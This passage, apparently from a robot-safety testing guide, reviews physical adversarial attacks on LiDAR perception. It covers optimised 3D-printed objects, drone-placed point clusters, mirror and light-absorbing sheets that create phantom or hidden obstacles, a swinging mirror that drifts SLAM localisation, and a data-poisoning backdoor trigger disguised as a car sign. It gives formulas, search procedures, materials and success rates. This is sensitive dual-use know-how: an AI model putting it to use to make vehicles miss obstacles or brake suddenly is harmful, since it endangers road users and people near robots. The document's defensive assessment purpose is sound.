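The attacker starts with a simple shape, such as a cube or a sphere, stored as a mesh of flat triangles joined at their corners (vertices). A simulator sends out rays in the directions of the real sensor's beams and calculates where each ray first meets a triangle. It adds these points to a recorded street scan and removes the background points that the object would block. The detector then gives each candidate box in the combined point cloud a confidence score. A loss function combines the scores into one number, which falls as the detector becomes less confident. The attacker's program moves every vertex slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the cycle.

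Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, used this loss to hide a car:

L = −Σ IoU(b, b\*) log(1 − s_b) + λ Σ ‖δ_i‖²

The first sum covers the candidate boxes b that overlap the car's true box b\*, and s_b is the detector's score for each. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a box that fits perfectly, a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 0.11. In the second sum, δ_i is the distance between a vertex and the average position of its neighbours, so spikes increase the loss. The factor λ sets the weight given to smoothness. The program also limits the object's size, since otherwise the object could keep growing.

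To find the direction that lowers the loss, a gradient method multiplies the effects of each step:

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂p · ∂p/∂v

Here v stands for the vertices, p for the simulated LiDAR points and x for the detector's input. If one factor is zero, the whole product is zero and gives no direction for moving the vertices. This happens when software such as Apollo counts the points in each grid cell. Moving a point by a millimetre usually changes no count, so the derivative is zero. The simulator causes little trouble, because tilting a triangle moves a point smoothly along its ray.

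Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, solved this with a soft count. Each point adds a fraction to each of the eight nearest cells, and the fractions change smoothly as the point moves. An object that fools this smoothed version can still fail against the real software, so they sharpened the fractions until the soft count came close to the real one, and checked the results on Apollo.

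A black-box attacker has no gradient but can use evolutionary search instead. The program makes many randomly altered copies of the mesh, runs each through the simulator and the detector, keeps the copies with the lowest loss and alters those again. This needs many more runs, but it works with any detector that returns a score, so an assessor who has only the finished software can use it too. Tu and colleagues compared the two methods on one detector and found that evolutionary search did about as well as the gradient method.

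In both simulators, a ray that hits the mesh always produces a point. A real surface that is dark or steeply tilted may return too little light, so the printed object can have fewer points than the simulated one.

### LiDAR-Adv and the rooftop object

Cao and his co-authors designed LiDAR-Adv to make version 2.0 of Apollo miss the adversarial object itself, which could be something like a box lying in the road. They simulated the beams of a Velodyne HDL-64E and tried 45 combinations of position and orientation for each object size. The gradient method hid an object with 50-centimetre edges in 32 of the 45 trials (71 per cent) and one with 75-centimetre edges in 23 (51 per cent). Evolutionary search hid them in 28 and 16 trials respectively. The larger object is presumably harder to hide because it catches more beams. At 50 centimetres, the two methods differ by only four trials, too few to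 show that one is better.

A moving car scans an object from many positions, so they also optimised a single object for several positions. In simulation, it stayed hidden in 96 of 100 trials at new positions up to 50 centimetres away, and in 91 of 100 at 50 to 100 centimetres.

For the physical trial, they 3D-printed such an object at full size, put it on a road and drove past it with an HDL-64E. Apollo missed it in all 36 frames (single scans). It detected a plain box of the same size, put in the same place, in 12 of 18 frames. Without the box, the trial would have overstated the attack, because Apollo missed even an ordinary box a third of the time. The frames also seem to come from a single drive past each object. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so 36 missed frames are much weaker evidence than misses on 36 separate drives would be.

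LiDAR-Adv could also change an object's label, for example to "pedestrian", and succeeded in 75 per cent of simulated attempts. This matters only if the gate responds differently to different labels, because a robot that stops for anything it detects would still stop.

The printed object still produced returns in the point cloud, but Apollo failed to report an object there. A single-line scanner with the 2.79-milliradian step used earlier would get about 36 returns from an object 50 centimetres wide at 5 metres if its scan plane crosses the object, and Nav2's default rule requires four. A point-counting gate would therefore probably stop the robot for an object that Apollo misses, although this is a calculation, not a measurement.

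In 2020, Tu and colleagues optimised a single object to hide any car that carried it on its roof. They used cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and validated the object on a separate set of 6,544 cars. The four detectors in the study used only the positions of the points. The object hid 77.3 per cent of cars from PIXOR, whose input is a grid of occupied cells, and 80.9 per cent from a variant that uses point density. It hid 57.5 per cent from PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3 per cent from PointRCNN, which processes the raw points. The study simulated the object in recorded scans and did not include a physical trial.

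The effect of distance depended on the detector. PointRCNN almost never missed cars close to the sensor. Tu and his co-authors suggest this is because it proposes a box from every point, and a nearby car has too many points for the attack to suppress them all. PIXOR's density variant was easiest to fool when the car was close. A test at a single distance could therefore miss the distances at which a gate is weak.

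The study also used a strict test for detection, counting a car as missed unless a detected box overlapped its true box with an IoU above 0.7. If the detector reports a box of the right size but shifts it 71 centimetres along a 4-metre car, the IoU drops just below 0.7 and the attack counts as a success, even though most gates would still brake for that box. The study therefore also plots detection over a range of IoU thresholds, but an assessor would do better to record whether the gate reacted.

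A plain sphere the size of the optimised object had little effect on PIXOR's density variant, but ordinary roof loads had a larger effect. The next table gives the share of cars PIXOR missed with each load, first in its normal shape and then after an optimisation that could move each vertex up to 3 centimetres.

| Object on the roof | Normal shape | Optimised shape |
|---|---:|---:|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
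| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An unaltered couch hid almost a quarter of the cars with no attacker involved. For the chair, optimisation added only nine percentage points.

### Ordinary objects in the wrong place

In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), Zhu, Miao and colleagues searched for positions to place objects and left the objects' shape open. They took 200 KITTI scans with one target car each and added small random clusters of points above the car. L(X) is the detector's highest confidence in the car with a cluster at every position in the set X. The attack succeeds once L(X) falls below the detection threshold.

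The search tries many random sets, then removes a few positions at a time to find out which ones matter. Each position gets a score:

W = exp(L₀ − L(X)) · mean[exp(L(X∖X′) − L(X))]

L₀ is the confidence without any clusters, and X′ is a removed group that contains the position. Suppose a set of clusters lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. If removing one position raises it to 0.8, that position scores exp(0.4) × exp(0.3), or about 2.0. A position whose removal changes nothing scores about 1.5.

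With the largest search, the attack hid the car from PIXOR in 93 per cent of the scans and needed about five positions on average. More than half of the successful attacks needed only one or two. The high-scoring positions were mostly around the car's outline as seen from above. Adding points there lowered the detector's confidence, while adding them at the lowest-scoring positions raised it slightly. This is good evidence that the effect depended on where the points were added, and not merely on their presence.

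Zhu and colleagues also repeated the rooftop attack, which uses a shaped object, on the same scans. When positioned exactly, the shaped object succeeded in 77 per cent of them and the placed clusters in 82 per cent. A shift of 15 centimetres cut the shaped object's rate to 43 per cent but the clusters' rate only to 78 per cent. Distorting the shape by 5 centimetres cut the shaped object's rate to 54 per cent and did not affect the clusters. The comparison is a little unfair because the placement attack used about four clusters against one object. Even so, a tester who puts a shaped object slightly out of position may see it fail and wrongly conclude that the gate is robust.

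For the physical trial, the researchers recorded the target car in advance, computed two positions and had a drone hover at each. A car with an Ouster OS1-64 sensor then drove towards the target from 30 metres to 5 metres at about 2 metres per second. Each drone added only three to five points. PIXOR missed the target in 88.5 per cent of 801 frames. In approaches from directly behind, the miss rate was 100 per cent beyond 20 metres and 82 per cent between 5 and 10 metres.

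The 801 frames amount to about six approaches, since an approach of 25 metres at that speed takes 12.5 seconds, or 125 frames at 10 scans per second. That fits the trial's three directions and two scenes. The positions also suited those scenes, and Zhu and his co-authors warn that positions computed for one street may not work on another.

Segmentation models label every point in a scan as vehicle, ground, vegetation and so on. In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for positions where added clusters of points would make a model label a car's points as ground. With five clusters added to real traffic scans from a public dataset, the five models tested mislabelled 62 to 82 per cent of the car's points. Clusters at random positions had little effect. The chosen positions had to work on a run of consecutive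 frames, and for one model, increasing the run from 5 frames to 30 reduced the share of mislabelled points from 83 to 55 per cent. For a similar attack that made the model label road as vegetation, which could cause a false stop, the share fell from 78 to 36 per cent.

They then set up three pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove towards it from 20 metres to 5 metres. Over 70 frames, the model mislabelled 97.7 per cent of the car's points, but the car disappeared completely in only 54 frames, or 77 per cent. In each of the other 16, between 5 and 10 points were still labelled "vehicle", enough for a gate that needs four. Most of these 16 frames were recorded within 10 metres of the car, where it disappeared completely in 12 of 23 frames. (The counts by distance add up to 56 hidden frames, not 54.) The attack's success rate is therefore 97.7 per cent by points and 77 per cent by frames,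 but the attack fails completely if detecting the car in one nearby frame is enough to make the approaching vehicle stop.

With two traffic signs and a billboard in place of the cardboard, the attack's success rate was 95.8 per cent by points, which supports the claim that shape hardly matters here. The rate fell to 72.3 per cent when a second car drove past the parked one, so results from an otherwise empty car park may overstate how well the attack works.

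### Why shaped objects weaken outside the simulator

Optimisation adjusts the vertices of a mesh, but a real beam seldom hits a vertex. *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a main reason shaped objects lose their effect in physical trials. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 17.5 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Some sensors have a vertical step of 2 degrees, which leaves gaps of 35 centimetres at 10 metres. A bump smaller than the gap may fall between the beams, and a small movement of the sensor or the object changes which bumps they hit. On a jagged surface, neighbouring spots can also differ considerably in depth, so a beam that just misses the intended spot can produce a point well away from the intended one.

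Optimising over many positions and angles helps somewhat. MSF-ADV, an attack on cameras and LiDAR together, did this, but mainly with small objects such as traffic cones and boxes. AE-Morpher instead rebuilds a finished adversarial object. It simulates many scans to find the vertices that contribute most to the attack, replaces them with flat surfaces that the beams can hardly miss, and removes detail that contributes little.

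In simulation, the rebuilt objects raised the average success rate by 39 per cent and covered about two thirds less area. In real-world tests, an object placed on a car hid it in 71.4 per cent of cases on average as the distance changed by 12 metres. The objects cost less than 15 dollars and needed no 3D printer. They are also more useful to an assessor than the older jagged ones, because when a jagged object fails to fool the gate, the beams may have missed its important details. A failed attack with a flat-surfaced object is better evidence about the gate.

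Judging from geometry, the balance is different for most indoor robots. At 2 metres, the 128-channel sensor described earlier has beams about 1.2 centimetres apart, so it would capture much of the detail but also give the detector many more points. A single-line scanner detects only the slice of an object in its scan plane, so a load on a roof is irrelevant.

### Comparing attacks under one protocol

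The success rates so far count different things: positions for LiDAR-Adv, cars for the rooftop object and points for segmentation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* that few studies share their code or set-up, and that hardware differences make fair comparison difficult. Their framework treats every attack with a shaped object as a search for the buildable mesh with the lowest loss over many scans. The starting shape, the position and the loss can vary. Their standard case is a sphere on a car's roof, and their baseline is the rooftop attack of 2020. The attacker optimises the object on one set of scans, and the test uses different scans in a driving simulator.

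They define the attack success rate as

ASR = (p₀ − p_a) / p₀

where p₀ and p_a are the detector's average precision without and with the object. A fall from 88 to 44 per cent gives a rate of 50 per cent. Average precision drops when a detector misses cars, but also when it reports cars that do not exist, so this rate mixes missed obstacles with phantoms. The framework also reports the object's volume, its area seen from above and its smoothness, which makes it harder to pass off a larger object as a cleverer one.

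Its five detectors date from 2018 to 2021. PointPillars and PointRCNN were among the targets in 2020, and the others are SECOND, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN. PIXOR and Apollo, the targets of the most successful earlier attacks, are missing, so those attacks' success rates remain historical results for those two systems. Cheng and colleagues did confirm the more basic finding that a physical object can fool a detector using a real LiDAR. They 3D-printed an object from the simulator and put it on a small car. They left this physical test out of the formal protocol because physical set-ups are expensive and hard to standardise. For a gate with a more recent detector, the assessor's own trial is therefore much better evidence than any of the published percentages.

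### Running the test on a robot

Each run with a shaped object needs a matching run with a plain object of the same size and material in the same place. The effect of the shape is the difference between the two miss rates. For LiDAR-Adv's physical trial, this is 100 minus 33, or 67 percentage points, and for the couch it is 45. When the attack depends on placement, the control uses the same objects at random positions. A run with only the obstacle shows whether the gate normally detects it. If the gate misses the plain object as often as the shaped one, the shape isn't causing the misses, but the gate has an ordinary fault that still needs fixing.

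"Equal size" needs an exact definition. Tu and colleagues' formula lets each vertex lie up to 0.7 metres from the centre along each horizontal axis, so the object can be up to 1.4 metres wide, but Zhu and colleagues describe the same attack as using an object 0.7 metres wide. The assessor should record the outer dimensions of both objects and the number of returns from each, since two objects of equal size can reflect different numbers of beams. Testing at least two sizes is also worthwhile, because LiDAR-Adv's results changed so much between 50 and 75 centimetres.

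The distance range should extend from where the gate normally first detects the obstacle to the last point at which the robot can stop. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.9 metres to stop. The drone and cardboard trials both ended at 5 metres, so they did not test the distances that matter most for such a robot. Both attacks weakened as the distance shrank, which is mildly reassuring, but PIXOR's density variant showed the opposite pattern.

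The robot should approach from several directions and along slightly different lines. Between runs, the tester should remove the object and put it back, so that the results include realistic placement errors. Some runs should include people or vehicles moving nearby. Speed matters even if it does not change the result for each frame. In the cardboard study, the success rate stayed between 96 and 99 per cent from 5 to 25 miles per hour. But at 10 scans per second, a 15-metre approach gives about 67 frames at 5 miles per hour and 13 at 25, so the gate has fewer chances to detect the car at higher speed.

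For this reason, the assessor should count success per approach as well as per frame. An attack succeeds on an approach if the gate does not command a stop before the last safe point. The rate per frame cannot replace this count because it does not show whether the misses fall in the same approaches. In the drone trial, PIXOR missed the car in 82 per cent of the frames between 5 and 10 metres on approaches from behind. Crossing that stretch takes 2.5 seconds, or about 25 frames. The chance of missing the car in all of them would be about 0.7 per cent (0.82²⁵) if each frame were independent, and 82 per cent if the misses always came together.

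A gate that uses a protective field or counts points needs less testing, because shape alone should rarely hide a solid object from it. A few approaches with a shaped object and its plain control can confirm that the robot stops for both. For a gate with a detector, a useful report of the results would be "The detector missed the shaped object in 82 per cent of frames and the plain one in 30 per cent. The robot failed to stop in 3 of 20 approaches with the shaped object and in none of 20 with the plain one."

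## Test the gate with mirrors, dark sheets and surface coverings

A patch does not need a computed shape. A reflective sheet on the road, a mirror beside the route and a painted plate on a car are all flat and cheap, and each has misled perception software in physical trials. The sheet makes a detector report a car on an empty road. A fixed mirror can add a phantom obstacle or hide a real one, and a swinging mirror shifts the robot's estimated position. The painted plate works only on a detector whose training data the attacker has altered. A vehicle braked on its own in response in only one of these studies.

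### A gap in the road that looks like a car's shadow

A car blocks the beams that would otherwise reach the road behind it, leaving a gap in the point cloud called its shadow. Detectors learn from scans in which nearly every car has a shadow. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a shadow alone could make a detector report a car. In its attack, Shadow Hack, a flat sheet on the road sends almost no light back to the sensor, so the ground returns disappear over roughly the area of a car's shadow. The detector then reports a car where there is none.

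Shadow Hack depends on how people labelled the training data. KITTI's annotators drew boxes around cars even where the LiDAR had measured no points, so a model trained on KITTI can learn that an empty area may be a car. The attack failed against models trained on two other datasets, which label only objects that contain points.

The researchers chose the sheet's shape by simulating many candidates at distances between 7 and 17 metres. For each candidate, they counted the distances at which the detector's confidence exceeded its threshold, and they kept a shape with the highest count. This search needs only the detector's scores, so an attacker could run it on a similar model without knowing its parameters. The attacker would also need to know the sensor type and a point on the vehicle's route. The best shapes were nearly rectangular, like the shadows of KITTI's cars, and the sheet had to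 be several metres long. A sheet that long would be easy to notice in a warehouse aisle, although it can pass for a puddle from a distance.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested three materials on asphalt with five sensors mounted 1.73 metres above the ground, at distances from 1 to 14 metres. The next table shows the removal rate, which is the share of the asphalt's returns that disappeared when the material covered it.

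| Sensor (wavelength) | Mirror sheet, average | Infrared-cut window film | Infrared-absorbing cloth |
|---|---:|---|---|
| VLP-16 (905 nm) | 99.8% | 97.5% on average | 99.5% on average |
| OS0-64 (865 nm) | 98.3% | 97.2% on average | Below 10% at most distances |
| OS1-64 (865 nm) | 98.2% | 99.2% at 4 m, 93.3% at 10 m | Below 10% at most distances |
| QT128 (940 nm) | 96.5% | About 100% at 5–7 m, often below 50% elsewhere | Below 10% at most distances |
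| M1 (905 nm) | 99.0% | 88.5% on average | Low |

The cloth is the best reason for testing with the robot's own sensor. It removed nearly everything on the VLP-16 and almost nothing on most of the others. Wavelength alone cannot explain the difference, because the M1 also works at 905 nanometres. The researchers suggest that the VLP-16 has a weaker pulse or a less sensitive receiver, which fits the range equation. They also suggest that the cloth absorbed poorly because the light struck it at a shallow angle. But a smooth matt surface should return less light at such an angle, so any effect of the angle probably came from the cloth's fibres standing up towards the sensor.

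These rates apply to a surface lying on the ground. A beam from 1.73 metres up reaches the road 10 metres away at an incidence angle of about 80 degrees, where matt asphalt returns only about a sixth as much light as it would head-on. An upright obstacle returns much more, so the same film wrapped around a post could remove a far smaller share. The researchers also recorded only ten scans at each distance, with the sheet motionless. On the OS1-64, the mirror sheet's rate fell to 84 per cent at 13 metres, probably because the handmade sheet was uneven. At 11 and 12 metres they could not measure a rate because the sheet lay between two rings of beams on the ground and no beams hit it.

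### Shadow Hack by distance

The researchers simulated the attack on the PointPillars detector using a sheet that returned no light. In the first street they tried, the detector reported a car in every scan from 11 to 21 metres and in none at 9 metres or less. In five streets, the attack's success rate was above 90 per cent almost everywhere between 12 and 19 metres.

They then put a mirror sheet on a real road and recorded 50 scans at each of five distances with a stationary OS1-64. The table gives the share of scans in which each detector reported a car.

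| Distance | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

In simulation, both detectors had also reported a car at 20 metres, and SECOND-IoU had done so at 15. The simulation therefore predicted the basic effect correctly but overstated its range. Both tests counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1 as a success, which is a low threshold and the software toolbox's default. A driving system with a higher threshold would presumably report fewer phantom cars, but the study doesn't give success rates for higher thresholds.

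A moving vehicle may pass through the effective range quickly. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the 5 metres between the two successful distances in about 0.36 seconds, which is three or four scans at 10 scans per second. Tracking software that requires an object to persist might ignore such a short detection. A robot at 1.5 metres per second would collect about 33 scans over the same stretch. In the only test with a moving vehicle, which was simulated, PointPillars reported a car in 33 of 80 scans as the vehicle approached from 30 metres.

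The attack's effective range depends on the spacing of the rings that the beams trace on the ground. With a simulated VLS-128, the attack worked from 4 to 12 metres and from 21 to 30 metres, but failed between 14 and 18 metres, where the rings are less than 0.57 metres apart. Raising the OS1-64 by 30 centimetres moved the range of complete success from 11 to 21 metres to 15 to 22 metres. For a given sensor, ring spacing grows roughly with the square of distance and is inversely proportional to mounting height. A sensor 0.4 metres above the floor would have the same spacing at about half the distance, so an assessor should look for the effect at roughly 5 to 10 metres. This range is only a calculation, and it matters only if the robot has a detector trained on similar labels.

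Gates without a detector should respond differently. Removing floor returns adds no points to a stop zone, so Nav2's four-point rule would not stop the robot. An occupancy grid may leave the cells over the sheet unknown, and the robot's response depends on how it is set to treat unknown cells. Indoors, a mirror sheet on the floor can also reflect the beams to shelves or the ceiling. By the mirror formula, a shelf edge 1.5 metres above the floor then appears 1.5 metres below it. Software that looks for stairs and pits could mistake those points for a hole, while software that discards everything below the floor would remove them and again leave a gap in the floor returns.

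Water droplets on the mirror sheet weakened the attack by scattering enough light back to the sensor to spoil the gap. Bending, scratches and dirt can have the same effect, so a sheet may fail to fool the gate only because it is in poor condition. The tester should record the sheet's removal rate on the day of the trial.

### From a mirror to the map, the detector and the brakes

Yahia and colleagues traced the effect of mirrors through to a vehicle's braking. Their Kia Soul had an Ouster OS1-128 on its roof and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with the CenterPoint detector. At the edge of a junction, they set up a board with two, four or six mirror tiles, which reflected the beams onto a roadside structure and created a phantom. To record the effect on perception, they had a driver approach from about 20 metres away at 8 kilometres per hour and make the turn. The next table shows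 how Autoware interpreted the phantom.

| Mirror tiles | Occupancy grid | Detector |
|---:|---|---|
| 2 | Thin line of occupied cells | "Unknown" object, low confidence |
| 4 | Dense cluster of occupied cells | Car, 65% confidence |
| 6 | Occupied area about the size of a vehicle | Car, 74% confidence |

The percentages are the scores the detector gave its detections and do not show how often the attack worked. The two-tile result matters more to an assessor because Autoware's later modules treated even the "unknown" object as an obstacle, so the false object does not have to be classified as a car for an attack on this gate to work.

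The researchers then set up six tiles and had the car drive itself through the same kind of turn at 8 kilometres per hour, with a safety driver on board. They tried three mirror angles. At one, the phantom appeared when the car was already deep in the turn, and the car stopped abruptly. At another, the car stopped as it entered the turn, and at the third, it stopped well before the junction. At the middle angle, the phantom also flickered from scan to scan, which could make a planner alternate between braking and driving on.

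This is the section's strongest evidence that a passive surface can cause a false stop, because a real vehicle braked under its own control. The paper reports that the car stopped "in every successful attack", but not how many runs there were or how many failed, so the success rate is unknown. At 8 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs only about 0.8 metres to stop, so the test also provides little evidence about the danger at road speeds.

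To test higher speeds, Yahia and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator. With all three mirror arrangements they tested, the simulated car braked from more than 25 kilometres per hour to zero in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. However, the simulator added the phantom's points directly to the scan. It added about 200 for the smallest mirror, while the corresponding trials with the real sensor produced no more than 25. The car behind also used a basic rule for keeping its distance. The simulation shows that a dense phantom could lead to a collision, but not that the smallest mirror would produce such a phantom.

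A phantom appears only while the sensor, mirror and object are positioned so that the mirror reflects the laser beam onto the object and back to the sensor. A larger mirror produces the phantom over a wider range of distances and with more points, while the mirror's angle mainly determines where the phantom appears. A robot that drives straight at a mirror may therefore never record a phantom that it would record on a curve, so the test should include the turns on its actual route.

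### How a mirror hides an obstacle

In the other half of the study, the researchers placed a 50-centimetre-high traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car, with a mirror between them. They made two 10-second recordings at each of four angles. The cone disappeared from the point cloud in every arrangement, and Autoware marked its position in the occupancy grid as free space, even though both the cone and the mirror stood in the way.

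An absorbing sheet would have left a gap in the LiDAR data, but the mirror filled it with returns from the road, which Autoware treated as more drivable ground. According to the mirror formula, an upright mirror changes a reflected point's horizontal position but not its height, so flat ground in front of the mirror appears as flat ground behind it. This stays true when the mirror is turned from side to side, which probably explains why all four angles worked.

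That makes a mirror more dangerous than a dark surface for a gate that uses an occupancy grid. Mapping software commonly marks every cell between the sensor and a return as free. If a beam strikes the mirror at 3 metres but its return appears at 6, the software clears the cells between the sensor and the 6-metre point, including those that contain the mirror and the obstacle. A rule that stops the robot for unknown cells does not help, because the software has marked these cells as free. The occupancy grid in the cone trial is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not isolate this mechanism.

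A single-line safety scanner sends its beams parallel to the floor, so an upright mirror would redirect them to walls or equipment instead of the ground. The mirror may still hide the obstacle, producing either a phantom farther away or no return. But the mirror's edge, a frame or dust could produce enough returns to trigger the protective field. None of these effects was measured on a certified scanner in the mirror studies.

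The car also never drove towards the hidden cone, so the experiment shows a missed obstacle in the point cloud and the map, but not a collision or a missed stop. The obvious next test is to drive the robot towards a foam obstacle, with a second gate that can stop it independently, and to repeat the approach with a matt board in place of the mirror.

### A swinging mirror and a wrong position

Many robots find their position by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software compares each scan with earlier ones, calculates how the robot must have moved for the surfaces to line up, and adds that movement to its previous position. This works as long as most of the matched surfaces stand still. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) exploited this assumption with a mirror that swings from side to side beside the robot's route.

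When the mirror turns by an angle Δθ between two scans, a phantom point moves by

L = 2r sin Δθ

where r is the distance between the phantom and the mirror. A turn of half a degree moves a phantom 10 metres from the mirror by about 17 centimetres. SLAM software can mistake part of that shift for movement of the robot. It usually rejects matches between points that lie too far apart, so a fast swing would make the phantoms useless to the attacker. A slow swing keeps them close enough to be accepted. If the remaining error were 1 centimetre per scan in a constant direction, it would grow to a metre in 10 seconds at 10 scans per second.

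The attacker needs to know the route but not the SLAM software. To place the mirror, the researchers' program adds the share of points the mirror blocks to the share of phantom points it creates, over the whole route. The researchers tested the placement with three SLAM programs in 20 simulated runs each. The table gives the position error as the root mean square distance from the reference path.

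| SLAM program | No mirror | Mirror placed at random | Optimised placement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 m | 0.43 m | 3.31 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 m | 0.43 m | 2.29 m |
| GLIM | 0.21 m | 0.55 m | 2.90 m |

Phantoms caused most of the localisation error. Errors were between 2.24 and 3.26 metres when the simulation only added phantoms, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 metres when it only removed the points behind the mirror. A dark sheet of the same size should therefore harm localisation much less than a mirror, at least in this setting.

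For the physical trial, Nagata and colleagues mounted a Hesai AT128 LiDAR on an electric wheelchair and recorded a drive past a full-length mirror. Wind made the motorised stand unreliable, so they swung the mirror by hand. The position error was 6.03 metres for KISS-ICP, 4.77 for GLIM and 3.46 for FAST-LIO2. GLIM and FAST-LIO2 also use an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, but it did not prevent the error.

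The attack worked even though the AT128 fingerprints its pulses, because the mirror returned the sensor's own light. The errors were larger than in the simulation, which used a different sensor. The researchers attribute this to the AT128's finer resolution and narrower field of view, since phantoms can make up a larger share of a narrow scan. Other robots with narrow forward-facing sensors may have the same weakness, while a sensor that scans all the way around has more unaffected surfaces to match.

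The trial gives one error for each program, with no spread over repeated drives, and has no outdoor run with a randomly placed mirror. Neither the simulation nor the trial includes a motionless mirror in the optimised position, so it is unclear how much the swinging contributes. An ordinary fixed mirror may cause a good part of the error. An assessor should test a fixed mirror first, because it is simpler and many buildings already contain one.

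The mirror must also stand close to the route. In simulation, the advantage of optimised placement largely disappeared when the nearest distance exceeded 3 metres. Robots in aisles and corridors often pass closer than that to a wall. Within this distance, an attack with a placement error of up to half a metre and 5 degrees was still stronger than one with random placement, so a tester does not need to position the mirror perfectly.

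### Why position matters to a gate

An error in the robot's estimated position is dangerous when a gate uses a stored map, which may contain a slow zone before a crossing or a keep-out zone around a staircase that the sensor cannot detect. If the estimated position lags 3.5 metres behind the true one, the robot travels 3.5 metres into the slow zone before it starts to slow down, which takes about 2.3 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. The error does not affect protective fields or Nav2's stop zones, because both are defined relative to the robot.

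An occupancy grid built over many scans can also misplace obstacles. It keeps obstacles that have left the sensor's view, and errors in the robot's estimated movement shift their positions relative to the robot. If the heading is off by 5 degrees, a stored obstacle 10 metres away shifts by almost 90 centimetres. The gate may then treat the obstacle's real location as clear and the space beside it as blocked. Fresh returns still place visible obstacles at the right distance, so the error mainly affects decisions about obstacles the robot has stopped measuring or never could measure.

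Nagata and colleagues measured position estimates, not the wheelchair's steering or any gate. Their safety reference is 0.29 metres, the deviation at which a car leaves its lane on an urban road. Even the randomly placed mirrors caused a larger deviation on average. For an indoor robot, the assessor should use the map to find the smallest position error that would move the robot past the edge of a safety zone before it reacts, and set that as the limit.

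### A trigger planted during training

The attacks so far target a detector trained on unaltered data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters part of the training data so that the model learns to make a chosen error whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) designed a physical trigger for LiDAR detectors, a painted plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign on a car's rear window.

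The attacker adds simulated returns from such a plate to cars in some of the training scans, then shrinks or deletes those cars' labeled boxes. A developer who uses this data unknowingly trains the detector to treat a car with the plate as tiny or absent. The attacker can do this without accessing the developer's computers or knowing the model's design. The plate works well as a trigger on the rear window because glass normally returns few points, so the plate stands out.

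The simulated plate must resemble the real one, including its intensity. For this, the researchers used the Oren–Nayar model, which describes how rough matt surfaces reflect light in different directions. They averaged it over all angles, so that a program can assign an intensity without knowing how the plate faces the sensor:

R ≈ (ρ/π)(A + 4B/3π)

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. For the white titanium dioxide paint, ρ is about 0.95, A is 0.70 and B is 0.38, which gives an R of 0.26.

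The averaging wrongly treats light as leaving the surface in a random horizontal direction relative to the one it came from. A LiDAR's laser and receiver sit side by side, so the receiver detects light that goes back almost exactly the way it came. Correcting for this raises the result of the calculation by about 40 per cent, to about 0.37.

The flaw may matter little in practice. On MVX-Net, a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data, the attack's success rate was 95.9 per cent with intensities calculated by the reflectance model and 91.8 per cent with random ones. It was 81.6 per cent with no intensities and 79.6 per cent with a fixed value. All four rates match fractions of 49, which suggests the test used 49 samples. If so, the attack succeeded on only two more samples with the calculated intensities than with random ones.

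The material had a clearer effect. The painted plate set off the error 95.9 per cent of the time, a copper plate 78.4 per cent and an aluminium plate 37.3 per cent. Ordinary printed paper versions of the sign set it off 46 to 51 per cent of the time, which shows that the detector had learned to respond to something more general than the paint. The formula that the researchers used to choose a material correctly ranked the paint first, but wrongly ranked aluminium second and paper last.

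### What the 93.5 per cent means

Chaturvedi and colleagues report a 93.5 per cent success rate for MOBA, measured on physical recordings of a car with the plate at various distances and angles. The figure matches the average over four detectors (VoxelNet, SECOND, PointPillars and MVX-Net) for the attack that shrinks the car's box, with 15 per cent of the training data altered. Two earlier backdoor attacks, which the researchers rebuilt with the same sign, reached only 34 to 50 per cent on the three detectors that use LiDAR alone.

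The paper defines success in this attack as the proportion by which the box shrinks, but many of its rates look like counts of successful samples. The 93.5 per cent could therefore be either the shrinkage or the share of samples in which the attack succeeded. Either way, the detector still reports something at the car's position, and a gate that brakes for any box in its path might still stop. The version that deletes the box, which is closer to a missed obstacle, succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases on VoxelNet but 58.3 per cent on MVX-Net.

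The share of altered data also matters. With 5 per cent of the data altered, the box-shrinking attack reached 70 per cent on VoxelNet and 65 per cent on MVX-Net. The KITTI training set in the study has 3,712 samples, so 5 per cent is about 186 scans and 15 per cent about 557. Someone who publishes an altered copy of a small public dataset could plausibly change that many. An outsider would find it much harder to alter the same share of a manufacturer's private collection.

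Unlike a mirror or a sheet, this attack requires access to the training data. An assessor can learn something about any robot's gate by putting a mirror in front of it, but testing with the wrong sticker reveals nothing about a backdoor. The affected detectors still scored about 90 per cent on clean data, so they would probably pass an ordinary acceptance test. To an unaltered detector, the plate is just another bright object. A protective field or point-counting gate has no training data to alter, and the plate does not remove the car's returns.

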